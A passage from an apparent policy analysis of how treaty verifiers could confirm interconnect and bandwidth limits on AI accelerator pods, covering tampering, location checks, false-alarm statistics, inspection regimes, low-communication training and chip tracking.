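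An operator needn't alter every chip, so the cost of altering each one matters less. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could act as bridges, each collecting its own pod's averaged gradients and passing them on. With one bridge in each pod of 128 chips, the operator would have to alter fewer than 1% of its accelerators.

The usual response is to supplement the chips' built-in limits and reports with inspections. CNAS (2024) argues that permanent signs of tampering may be enough if inspectors can visit occasionally. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends the same standard for treaties and compares it to the IAEA's approach. Sampling works fairly well. If one accelerator in 128 has been altered, inspectors who examine 294 at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one altered accelerator in their sample. An operator would also have to get past the limits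 on the cables, because a bridge needs a route out of the pod.

None of this would stop a state that no longer cared about being caught.

### Trust in the manufacturer

The company that installs the keys could keep copies or make extra chips with valid identities. A Chinese operator would have to trust that Nvidia had not done either at the US government's request, and American verifiers would have the same worry about Huawei's chips.

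This is the main reason Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor to be a separate chip with a published design that each side can check. They also raise the possibility of using three processors that vote, so that one faulty or compromised processor can't determine the result alone. But they acknowledge that if the chips are separate, someone could intercept accelerators before the guarantee processors are attached and use them without restriction. To prevent this, each accelerator would have to be built to work only with its own guarantee processor, which would still require trusting the accelerator's manufacturer, at least on that point.

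### Chips already in use

Accelerators that operators already own don't have these functions, and the number of such chips grows every month. O'Gara and colleagues therefore consider methods that work on existing chips especially valuable. A firmware update is the quickest of these methods, but an operator can decline to install it, and a chip without the update doesn't need a licence to run, so someone would have to confirm the installation on site.

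Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. For today's accelerators, this means the inspections, seals and network devices described earlier. A fixed set would become useful gradually, as operators replaced their chips, and for years a verifier would have to deal with sites that contained both old and new ones.

### Misuse of remote control

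A mechanism that lets a regulator change a pod's membership could also let it shut the pod down. Licences give the regulator the same power, since it can refuse to renew them. Petrie and colleagues think withholding renewal is the only reliable way to switch chips off remotely, because an owner could block a signal that ordered a chip to stop. Few governments would give a rival the power to shut down their data centres. A thief with the signing keys could do as much damage, as could a fault that made thousands of enclosures respond to tampering that hadn't happened.

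Petrie and colleagues propose two main protections. Changes to the rules would need signatures from several parties, such as most of the states in an agreement, so that no single government could impose or block them. Each device would also have a permanent set of baseline rules that the owner could always return to. Their leading candidate is a maximum cluster size, which would let owners who kept their chips in small, isolated groups keep using them whatever the regulator did.

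This also guarantees operators' freedom within the pod limit, which might make them more willing to accept it. But nobody can force owners to update a permanent baseline, so any mistake in it would be permanent. For example, if training methods improved until small groups of chips could be used together for training over the permitted bandwidth, the regulator couldn't lower the cap.

A more cautious option is for the chips to report their connections without enforcing limits. The regulator then cannot switch the chips off, and violations lead to inspections and penalties. This seems a more plausible first step for a treaty between rivals.

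### Location checks and the American bills

Lawmakers have so far shown much more interest in where chips are than in how they are connected. To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a random number over the internet and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area.

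Real internet connections are slower and less direct than a straight line at the speed of light, so most systems estimate a chip's distance from typical delays. O'Gara and colleagues note that an operator with an unusually fast private line could make a chip seem closer than it is. An operator that extracted a chip's private key could also put the key in another device and answer from there. According to Petrie and colleagues, location estimates are usually precise only to the level of a country, though using a server close to the chip can make them much more precise.

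The March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the security requirement on exported chips. Options include location checks over the internet and periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet the requirements.

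By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December the last committee chairman whose approval the act needed agreed to keep it in the final text. Congress had not yet passed that text, so the act was not law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

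On 30 November, before any law required it to act, Nvidia said it would make smaller cloud companies outside the United States use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits.

For an interconnect limit, a reliable location check would mainly support the count of accelerators. It could show, without anyone visiting, that an accelerator listed at a site in one country had not moved to another country. It would not reveal how the accelerators are connected, since an operator could join every pod in a hall without moving any chips.

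## Confidentiality, false alarms and suspected breaches

An operator that lets a verifier check its pods also reveals information about its business and security, which under a treaty may reach a rival state. Harack and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff. It is worst when the information is sensitive, when a check reveals far more than the agreement requires, and when the other side's intelligence services don't already have the information. Declaring the location of a 150-megawatt data centre reveals little, because anyone with satellite pictures can find it, but declaring how many customers it serves each night could reveal much more.

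### What each check reveals

| Check | What a verifier could learn | A way to reveal less | What the evidence loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and visits | Floor plans, chip counts, wiring, security arrangements | Show only the racks and cables that inspectors select | A count of the whole site |
| Cameras | Staff, routines, new equipment | Keep footage on site and release it after an alarm | Early review of unexplained openings |
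| Traffic counts | Customer demand, hour by hour | Report weekly totals, or only pass or fail | The size and timing of any excess |
| Power readings | How busy a pod is and perhaps what kind of work it does | Analyse the readings on site and send out the result | The chance to re-examine them with better software |
| Rerunning recorded work | Model weights and customers' messages, if the guarded cluster leaks | Release only a yes or no | The reason for a mismatch |
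| Reports from the chips | Each chip's identity and its links | Report only the size of each group | Which chips an inspector should examine |

A verifier that sees only weekly traffic totals can lose a lot of information. A cap of 0.125 MB/s allows 75.6 GB a week. If customers use half of that, the operator could send another 37.8 GB without exceeding the weekly limit, enough for four of the compressed 8.1 GB updates in Scher and Thiergart's training example. The weekly total also wouldn't show whether the operator sent the updates in bursts.

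A better option is for a device at the pod boundary to check traffic every minute and report once an hour whether the pod passed. For 1,000 pods, that is 8.76 million yes-or-no answers a year, or about 1.1 megabytes. Baker and colleagues favour such answers because they leak so little, but warn that a few kilobytes could be enough to reveal an algorithm. The operator would therefore still want to check what the device sends.

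However, a failed check is hard to interpret because the pod may have exceeded its cap by 1% for a minute or by a factor of 1,000 for an hour. The operator should therefore keep the detailed readings and send the verifier cryptographic hashes of them as it records them. After an alarm, the operator could release the readings, and the verifier could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had changed them.

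### Managed access and sealed facilities

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for inspecting sensitive sites called managed access. The host may remove papers, switch off displays and shroud equipment. It may also limit how many rooms the inspectors enter, as long as the inspectors choose which ones. A host that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way.

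A data centre's operator could cover screens, customer names and machines outside the declared pods. Covering parts inside a server is riskier, because a cover that hides a secret circuit board can also hide a network card. A sensible rule would ban covers on ports, cable ends and anything else that could carry data out of a pod. If the operator objected to inspectors seeing the inside of a server, it could quarantine that server and install one the inspectors had already examined.

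The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access and more automated checking at sites that matter to national security. They concede that other members may consider this unfair. Inspections would also be weakest at military data centres, where a government could most easily hide forbidden training.

Some evidence, such as model weights, is too sensitive for either side to hand over. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have examined and secured, where software could analyse the evidence and release only an agreed answer. This protects secrets well if the building is secure, but the verifier's analysts never see the data, so they can't spot anything odd and follow it up.

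Stored records also create a privacy risk. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting them, keeping them in the customer's own country, or deleting them after a short time, perhaps days. Storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of inference. The draft treaty gives an accused state five days to explain itself, so an operator that deleted records after three days would have lost them before the state's answer was due. An alarm should automatically stop the deletion of anything that might help explain it.

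### Eighty-eight false alarms a year

Suppose a site has 1,000 pods and its monitors raise one false alarm per 100,000 pod-hours. The pods run for 8.76 million pod-hours a year, so the verifier would receive about 88 false alarms a year, or about one every four days. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any country, so these inspections could not be the routine response to an alarm.

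A false-alarm rate of one per 100,000 is demanding. A simple byte counter might meet it, but the programs that recognise training from power readings fall far short of it. At the rate of Kimpson's single-accelerator monitor, a pod of 128 accelerators would produce about 1.5 million times as many false alarms as assumed here.

How likely is it that a particular alarm indicates a real breach? Bayes' rule gives the answer, which depends on how common breaches are:

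P(breach, given an alarm) = d × b / (d × b + f)

Here b is the number of real breaches per pod-hour, d is the chance that a breach sets off an alarm, and f is the number of false alarms per pod-hour. The formula leaves out a correction that is negligible when breaches are rare. Suppose the site has one real breach a year and the monitor detects 90% of breaches, counting repeated alarms from one breach as a single alarm. In an average year, the verifier would receive 0.9 real alarms and 87.6 false ones, so about 1% of alarms (0.9 / 88.5) would be real.

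The verifier could then consult a second source, such as the traffic counter at the other end of the cable. If that source confirms 90% of real breaches and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, 0.81 real alarms and 0.88 false ones remain each year, so a confirmed alarm has a 48% chance of being real. Confirmation by a third source of the same quality raises that chance to 99%.

| Real breaches a year | One signal | Two signals | Three signals |
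|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 8% | 89% |
| 1 | 1% | 48% | 99% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 99.9% |

Nobody knows which row is realistic, because no such treaty exists. Waiting for more signals to agree makes the verifier more certain of a breach, but it also means missing more breaches. The verifier catches 90% of breaches if it acts on one signal, 81% if it requires two to agree, and 73% if it requires three.

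The calculation depends on the signals being independent. Suppose both counters send their readings to the same database, and faults in that database cause a fifth of all false alarms. Those faults would affect both readings, so about 18 false alarms a year would show up on both counters. The chance that an alarm on both counters is real would fall from 48% to about 4%. A camera or a seal is therefore a better second source than another counter on the same network, even if it is less precise.

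Repeated alarms are also informative. If false alarms were spread randomly, a site of this size would have a pod with three in one year only about once a decade. But real faults tend to cluster, and in Lablup's records a few servers caused much of the trouble. Three alarms in one pod are therefore a good reason to send an inspector, but not enough to support an accusation.

### From a question to a power cut

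Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to ambiguous findings: requests for clarification, closer investigation, more intrusive checks, and then precautionary pauses and partial penalties. A similar series for pods might look like this.

| Response | Record that could settle the matter |
|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | An entry made before the alarm in the repair log or model-loading schedule that accounts for its time and size |
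| Release of stored records | Detailed traffic counts from both ends of the link, footage of the aisle, and data that matches the recorded fingerprints |
| Visit to the pod | The inspectors' signed comparison of its cables, seals and serial numbers with the declaration, plus a new test of the link |
| Suspension or power-off | A meter reading that confirms the pod is off, which shows that no breach is continuing but not whether one occurred |
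| Referral to the treaty body | The complete file, including the operator's reply and any disagreement among the inspectors |

Most cases should end at the first or second step. At the rates assumed above, a check against an independent second source would leave about one false alarm a year, which a visiting team could easily handle.

Simple questions have resolved serious suspicions before. In 1973 the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was building extra silos at its missile bases, which would have broken the first strategic arms agreement if they were for missiles. It raised the matter in a standing commission that the two countries had set up for such questions. The Soviet side said the silos were for launch control, and the Americans eventually agreed after gathering more intelligence.

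Baker and colleagues treat a pause as an emergency measure because switching off whole clusters is expensive, but switching off one pod costs far less. If the operator shut down a pod for a full day after each of the 88 false alarms, the site would lose 88 of its 365,000 pod-days, or 0.024% of its capacity. An agreement could therefore require the operator to isolate a suspect pod at once, while preparing its explanation. The operator should disconnect the data links first and cut the power only if the verifier still has doubts, because cutting the power erases the accelerators' fast memory, which may hold evidence.

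If there is a dispute about one pod, the operator can switch it off while the verifier watches the meter. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, four of the eight treaty proposals they compared include a kill switch, but resolving a dispute about one pod doesn't require giving a rival control of one.

Early isolation also saves time. Under the draft treaty, an accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the council orders a challenge inspection, the state has another 24 hours to grant access. Eight joined pods of 128 H100s would reach the draft's training ceiling in about 11 days, so the accused state could use more than half of that time without missing a deadline.

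### Faults, mistakes and deliberate breaches

A fault is unintended, as when a counter resets and reports an absurd total. Inspectors can usually reproduce it on a test bench, and the counter at the other end of the link shows normal traffic. Rarer causes, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, might explain an occasional anomaly, but not one every week. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found between one and 30 such errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At that rate, a site with 128,000 accelerators, each counted as one device, would have between one and 34 a year.

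A mistake is a real violation that nobody intended. A technician replacing a server might plug a cable into the neighbouring pod. The repair log would contain a matching job, the footage would show the technician at work, and the traffic would probably be small or brief. The operator should fix the cabling and change the procedure that allowed the error. Avellar and Grunewald would have inspectors put discrepancies, explanations and proposed corrections in the same report, which would let the next inspector check whether the operator made the corrections.

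Evidence that a breach was deliberate usually comes from signs of concealment or coordination. For example, the same extra cable might appear in four pods, with no repair log entry for any of them, and large volumes of traffic might cross the cables for days. Technical records can show what happened but rarely who ordered it, so the verifier may need to interview staff.

A careful cheater would try to make each violation look like a mistake. Baker and colleagues suggest imposing part of a penalty, or a penalty with some probability, so that a series of ambiguous incidents has consequences. This seems reasonable for repeated violations with poor explanations, but it would be a bad rule for alarms alone, since an honest operator would accumulate 88 false alarms a year.

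### How Iraq's missing records looked like missing weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors oversaw the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had already secretly destroyed many of them that summer and kept few records, so it could not later prove that they were gone. It also obstructed the inspectors, which Harack and colleagues attribute to Saddam Hussein's fear that inspections would expose the security apparatus that protected his regime.

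Foreign governments took the obstruction and the gaps in the records as signs of hidden weapons. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies concluded that aluminium tubes ordered by Iraq were for enriching uranium, although specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were for rockets. Claims about mobile biological laboratories depended largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying. The IAEA told the Security Council in March 2003 that the tubes were probably for rockets, but the American-led invasion began that month. Investigators who searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles.

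Obstruction was weak evidence because a secretive government with nothing to hide might behave similarly. An AI treaty can still punish a refusal to admit inspectors, but its members shouldn't treat the refusal as proof that pods are connected. Curveball's story also shows that several reports from the same source can amount to a single piece of evidence.

Data centre operators could face the same problem of missing records that Iraq did. An operator might scrap broken accelerators and be unable to account for them two years later. The destruction certificates in the draft treaty would prevent this.

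### Who should do the checking

| Inspecting body | Access | Skills | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's auditor | Broad, while the company consents | Can hire data-centre engineers | Weak, because the company pays |
| National regulator | Legal power to enter and demand records | Depends on budget and pay | Independent of the company but not of its own government |
| Rival state | Only what the treaty grants | Strong engineers and intelligence services | Independent of the operator, but has reasons to spy or exaggerate |
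| International body | What the treaty grants, probably with less resistance | Depends on the staff that members fund or lend | Neutral in principle but dependent on its members |

For domestic rules, the best arrangement seems to be a regulator that accredits private auditors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest this for exported chips. Under their proposal, the regulator would share its export data with auditors and set the type of inspection by a site's risk and past compliance. The regulator should also assign the auditors, since a company that can choose its own will prefer a lenient one.

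No treaty partner would accept the other side's regulator as the final judge. An international body looks more neutral, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that such bodies struggle to enforce agreements when relations between states are tense, that AI develops faster than diplomacy, and that the industry might capture its overseers. Under the draft treaty, the technical body would also pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Each country could then reach its own conclusions, but an operator would have to assume that anything it showed the international inspectors would also reach the rival country.

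Mixed teams would probably work best. Technicians from both sides would collect the same signed records together, and each side would analyse its own copy. The two sides might still disagree about what the records meant, but neither could claim that the other had invented them.

The draft is weaker on who can order a challenge inspection. The Executive Council must agree by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Inspectors stationed at a declared site wouldn't need the council's permission to examine a pod, but the veto would matter if the host shut them out or if the suspicion concerned another building. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes within 12 hours to stop it. A two-member council can't copy that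 rule exactly, but the draft could let either member order an inspection alone, within the annual limit of 20.

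## What a confirmed limit shows about AI training

If a verifier confirms all five claims at a site (the number of accelerators, the size of the pods, the closed boundaries, the capped traffic, and continuity between checks), it knows that the accelerators there are in isolated pods. But treaty partners want to know whether anyone is training a large new model, and they need three more premises to conclude that nobody is.

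1. Training such a model takes many pods, which have to exchange a great deal of data.
2. The cap slows that exchange so much that the training isn't worth attempting.
3. Nobody has enough accelerators outside the confirmed pods to do the training there.

Inspectors can't establish any of these by examining the site. How much data the pods must exchange depends on training methods, which researchers are still improving, and there may be accelerators at sites the inspectors haven't visited. The conclusion also depends on what counts as a large model. A cap may seriously hinder training a model ten times the size of today's without hindering the training of one that fits in a single pod.

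### How much a cap slows the largest runs

Lucid Computing has published the most detailed estimate of how much a cap would hinder secret training. It considers an operator training a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times Lucid's figure for current frontier models, on 72-accelerator pods capped at 125 MB/s. The operator would need at least 350 times as many accelerators, or 350 times as long, as it would without the restrictions. An AI research tool produced the analysis, and nobody has tested it on real machines.

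Because no pod has enough memory to hold the whole model during training, every token has to pass through at least 16 pods. Lucid's formula for the slowdown is

slowdown = T × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × B)

T is the number of tokens per second that one pod could process without a cap, here 12,000. S is the number of pods that share one copy of the model, here 16. Each token's results cross S − 1 boundaries on the way through the model, and corrections cross the same boundaries on the way back, hence the factor of 2. Each crossing transfers b bytes, about 8,200 if the operator compresses the data to a quarter of its size. B is the cap of 125 million bytes per second. The fraction f, here one-sixteenth, accounts for the random router, which delivers most of the data to pods that can't use it. The result is about 377, which Lucid reports as at least 350.

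Most of the assumptions favour the cheater, including that the machines never fail, that communication and calculation overlap perfectly, and that coordination outside the pods adds no delay. Without the compression, the slowdown rises to a factor of about 1,500. Conventional training would be far slower still, because a pod would calculate for about 9 seconds and then spend more than seven hours exchanging gradients.

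Lucid also converts the slowdown into time and money for an example training run of 10^27 operations. On 440 unrestricted pods, the run would take three months. With a roughly 370-fold slowdown, 10,000 pods (720,000 accelerators) would need about four years. The accelerators' lost working time would be worth $50 billion to $100 billion.

Training for four years is probably too long to be worthwhile. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates how long a developer can train before a competitor that starts later, with better chips and methods, would overtake it. This is about four and a half months at today's rate of progress, but about two years under a treaty that slowed progress sharply. A successful treaty would therefore give cheaters a reason to train for longer, and a cap that deters them today might not deter them under the treaty.

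Lucid's less favourable estimates fall within that limit. If two unproven techniques both worked, the slowdown would be a factor of about 140, and the same 10,000 pods would finish the run in a year and a half. If the operator could choose which pods were behind each router, the slowdown could be as low as a factor of 25, and the run would take just over three months. Lucid therefore proposes that the auditor assign the pods to routers.

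The slowdown also depends heavily on the size of the secret model. Lucid recommends redoing the calculation for smaller targets. If the amount of data at each crossing stays the same, its formula gives a slowdown of about 75 times for a model twice the size of the present frontier and about 25 times for one of equal size, because fewer pods share each copy. The cap is therefore much better at preventing a tenfold jump in model size than the next ordinary increase.

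All these estimates assume that the secret run fills the link the whole time. By Lucid's estimate, a pod serving text would carry only 5 or 6 MB/s, so months of traffic at 125 MB/s would look odd in any record. An operator that kept to 6 MB/s to avoid attention would slow its run by another factor of 20. A verifier gets considerably more protection if it records traffic totals as well as enforcing the cap. However, pods that handle many pictures would have a legitimate reason for heavier traffic.

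### What developers have trained over slow links

Low-communication training is the main challenge to the premise that training needs heavy traffic. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that large data centres have appealed to regulators because they are easy to detect and few organisations own them. Training with less communication could let large companies spread a run over several distant sites, or let volunteers train models together over the internet.

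Most of the public evidence on training over the internet comes from volunteer projects. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest such runs used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models. Their computation was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that volunteer networks will gather enough computing power this decade. That doubt offers a treaty partner little reassurance, because a state that has divided its data centres into pods already owns the accelerators and lacks only the fast links between them.

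Two later runs are further evidence that the methods work. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that a model with 72 billion weights, trained over ordinary internet connections, was competitive with models trained in data centres. Rahman puts the run at 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, and calls it the largest published run of its type. The comparison models included Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, so the result was still well behind the frontier.

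The other run is more relevant to Lucid's estimate. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe how 330 contributor machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run, which was 63% as efficient as a comparable data-centre run. Each contributor held only one of the model's seven stages, so activations had to travel over the internet, and the system compressed them by a factor of about 100.

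Lucid's floor of 350 assumes that a cheater can shrink activations at most fourfold, and its appendix describes even eightfold compression as unproven at frontier scale. If a hundredfold reduction worked for a model of 60 trillion weights, the formula would give a slowdown of about 15. That number is doubtful because Avraham and colleagues trained a model about 7,000 times smaller, and compression that does little harm at one scale may do more at another.

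The formula also leaves out the updates that different copies of the model exchange, which Lucid's appendix treats as negligible. By its own figures, these updates are about 2 megabytes per token, while the uncompressed activations it does count are about 1 megabyte. This looks like a mistake that a human reviewer should have caught. The omission makes the calculated slowdown too low, so it doesn't undermine the claim of "at least 350", but a cheater would have to shrink both kinds of traffic to get the slowdown anywhere near 15.

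The proposed caps differ greatly in how well they would resist these methods. Epoch AI gives a typical home upload speed as 60 megabits per second, or 7.5 MB/s. Lucid's cap is about 17 times faster, while Scher and Thiergart's cap of 0.125 MB/s is 60 times slower. The comparison is rough, because a home connection usually serves one or two graphics cards, while dozens of much faster chips share a pod's link. Still, developers have trained models over connections slower than Lucid's cap, and nobody appears to have published a large run over a link as slow as Scher and Thiergart's.

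### Why two opposite conclusions may both be right

Rahman finds that developers could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training by spreading the work over many sites, each too small to require registration, though this would cost more than training in one data centre. He thinks bandwidth caps would probably not stop them.

This conflicts with Lucid less than it seems to, because the caps that Rahman rejects would apply to the internet connections of sites that the authorities don't know about. A government could enforce them only by slowing everyone's internet, which he considers an extreme burden on the public and ineffective against states. At a declared site, however, inspectors know where each pod's link is and can put a device on it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin draw the same distinction. Rahman asks whether regulators can safely ignore chips that have only internet-speed links,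 while they ask what happens when a verifier makes the links much slower than normal. Rahman also accepts that RAND's Fixed Set, if it existed, would block the communication that these methods rely on.

Rahman also studies smaller models, comparable with Llama 3.1 405B, while Lucid studies one about 150 times larger, with 60 trillion weights. One of Lucid's pods has enough memory to train a model of Llama's size by itself, exchanging updates with other pods only rarely, but not enough to train the larger model. A cap of 125 MB/s could therefore fail to constrain training of the smaller model and still severely hinder training of the larger one.

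Neither estimate is certain. Rahman extrapolates his from experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights to models 10 to 300 times larger. *Covenant-72B* matched his predictions well, which is encouraging for the method, but he acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10^26 operations. Neither side has looked as closely at models somewhat too large to fit in one pod. Those should worry a treaty partner most, because they are the most likely next step for a developer that wants to move ahead discreetly.

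Rahman recommends that governments require registration of any cluster above a threshold for accelerator memory as well as for computing capacity. Memory determines how large a model a small site can train, and some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. He estimates that the extra threshold would raise the cost of a secret run of 10^25 operations by about half, though evasion would still be possible. He describes MIRI's draft treaty as counting only computing capacity, but it now counts accelerator memory too, so MIRI appears to have adopted his suggestion.

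### What a single pod can train

An interconnect limit doesn't restrict training that stays inside a pod, which matters more the faster the pod is. The table compares one of Lucid's pods, at the training speed assumed in Lucid's analysis, with a pod of 128 H100s working at half their peak rate.

| Operations | Example | 128 H100s | Lucid's pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty | 3 months | 40 days |
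| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | 9 months | 4 months |
| 10^25 | Threshold for stricter duties in the EU's AI Act | 2.5 years | 13 months |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B | 9 years | 4 years |
| 10^27 | Lucid's example of a frontier run | About 250 years | 110 years |

Pods of this size can't train a frontier model alone in any useful time. But one of Lucid's pods has enough memory to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 and could do so in four months. A site with 1,000 such pods could train 1,000 such models separately without sending anything unusual over its links. Lucid notes that no published method combines many pod-sized models into one that matches a single large model, but lists such a method among the developments to watch.

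Whether the limit is adequate therefore depends on the rule it supports. Pods of this size are small enough for an agreement that bans only models larger than today's, but too large for the draft treaty, with its ceiling of 10^24. To enforce the treaty, the verifier would need another way to detect training inside the pods, such as power readings or rerunning recorded work. Smaller pods would also help, since a pod of 32 H100s would need a full year to reach 10^24. It could still serve Llama 3.1 405B, though less efficiently.

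### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and ordinary use

Developers can also make an existing model more dangerous by fine-tuning it, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, according to a study cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For DeepSeek-V3, 1% is 3 × 10^22 operations, which a pod of 128 H100s could perform in under three days. The same pod would reach the draft treaty's separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of existing models in about nine days. Some fine-tuning methods adjust only a small fraction of the weights, so they also need less communication between chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether an interconnect limit would have much effect on these methods.

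Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because most of the work is inference, which generates the attempts at tasks that the model learns from. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a run in which more than 800 machines on the internet generated attempts for a model with 32 billion weights. These machines used four times as much computation as those that updated the weights.

On a site with isolated pods, those attempts would leave the pod as text, so a byte counter could not distinguish them from answers to customers. Traffic into the pod is more revealing, because pods that generate attempts need updated weights from time to time. Loading a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes 75 days under Scher and Thiergart's cap but less than two hours under Lucid's, so under Lucid's cap the verifier would have to notice unusually frequent model loading. Developers can tolerate some delay, however,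 because attempts by a slightly outdated version of the model are still useful. Nobody seems to have tested a realistic run of this kind against an interconnect limit, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin list it among the cases that most need study. If the whole process fits in one pod, the verifier can't learn anything about it from traffic across the pod's boundary.

The limit isn't meant to prevent harmful use of existing models. A pod sends out text at the same rate whether it is generating malicious software or recipes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that the method can't distinguish inference on two different models, so it can't confirm that a pod is running the permitted one. Models can also do more with the same weights if the operator lets them work longer on each question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that as this technique and fine-tuning improve, the distinction between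 training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. An interconnect limit depends on that distinction more than most other measures do.

### When the verifier has to change the cap

A cap that makes training impractical one year may not do so the next, so a verifier needs to review it regularly. The verifier would estimate how much traffic the best published training methods need for the smallest prohibited model, then calculate how much the current cap slows that training on current pods. From this, it would work out how long training would take on the pods an operator could divert, and compare that with how long the operator might be willing to wait. The verifier should leave a generous margin, because developers and governments may have better methods that they haven't published.

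If a new training method cuts traffic tenfold, the cap has to fall tenfold to impose the same slowdown. Lucid's cap would fall from 125 to 12.5 MB/s, which is still about twice what the company expects a text service to need but too little for a service that handles many pictures. A second tenfold cut, to 1.25 MB/s, would leave too little for text. Scher and Thiergart's cap is only one and a half times their estimate of normal inference traffic, so they could lower it much further only by compressing the text. The needs of honest users therefore limit how low a cap can go. If training methods ever work below that limit, no cap can separate training from inference, and the verifier will have to examine the content of the traffic.

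*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that the long-term usefulness of such limits is "increasingly questionable" for this reason. The warning seems justified for loose caps and small models. Limits can stay useful for longer when models are very large and caps are tight, though nobody can say for how many years.

Pod sizes need the same attention, because better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. Rahman uses an estimate that training efficiency currently triples each year. If that continued for two years, a pod that now needs four months to train a model matching DeepSeek-V3 would need about two weeks. He assumes that efficiency would improve by 50% a year under a treaty that slowed research, so the same pod would need nearly two months after two years. Lowering the bandwidth cap would not help in either case, because the training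 takes place entirely within the pod.

An agreement could specify in advance what triggers a review of the cap. Two obvious triggers would be a new generation of accelerators and a published training run in which a model above a stated size was trained over links slower than the cap. This would make it harder for a party that benefits from an outdated cap to delay changing it.

### Accelerators outside the confirmed pods

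Even a perfect check of one site covers only a small part of the world's computing power. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centre held less than 2% of the world's AI computing capacity. Declarations and inspections at other sites would cover much of the rest, but they can't reveal sites that a state chooses not to declare.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The figure rests on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

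The difference comes largely from cooling, as the table below shows. The last column uses the same rate per chip as the draft treaty's calculations.

| H100s on the site | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
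| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 4 months |

A site just too small for satellites to identify could therefore break the draft treaty's ceiling in little more than a day. A ceiling of 10^27 would be much easier to police, because a site of 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach it.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. A power company can see a constant load of 10 megawatts, but factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines have comparable loads. American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines.

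Most of the world's AI chips have no publicly confirmed location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers using permits, company documents and satellite pictures had located only 15% of 20.2 million chips. That search covered only large, visible data centres, so the other 85% are not necessarily hidden. Researchers had traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Many of the remaining 4.5 million probably belong to known firms too, but perhaps a million have no identifiable owner. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

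### Tracking chips from the factory

Site inspections start from what an operator declares, so a verifier also needs a separate count of existing accelerators. Chipmakers' production records are the best source for that count.

In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the verifier follows each new chip through fabrication, testing and packaging until technicians install it at a monitored site. Few companies would have to take part. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates chip registries as achievable in the near term.

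Factory records show that a chip exists and where it went first, but it takes a site inspection to confirm that the chip is still in its declared pod and hasn't been replaced with a convincing dummy. Inspections can't show how many other chips are missing without the factory records. Together they allow the kind of accounting that nuclear inspectors use, in which every chip made must be counted as at a declared site, destroyed, or missing. Tracking also makes training over many small sites harder to hide because, as Rahman points out, such training is less efficient and needs more chips in total.

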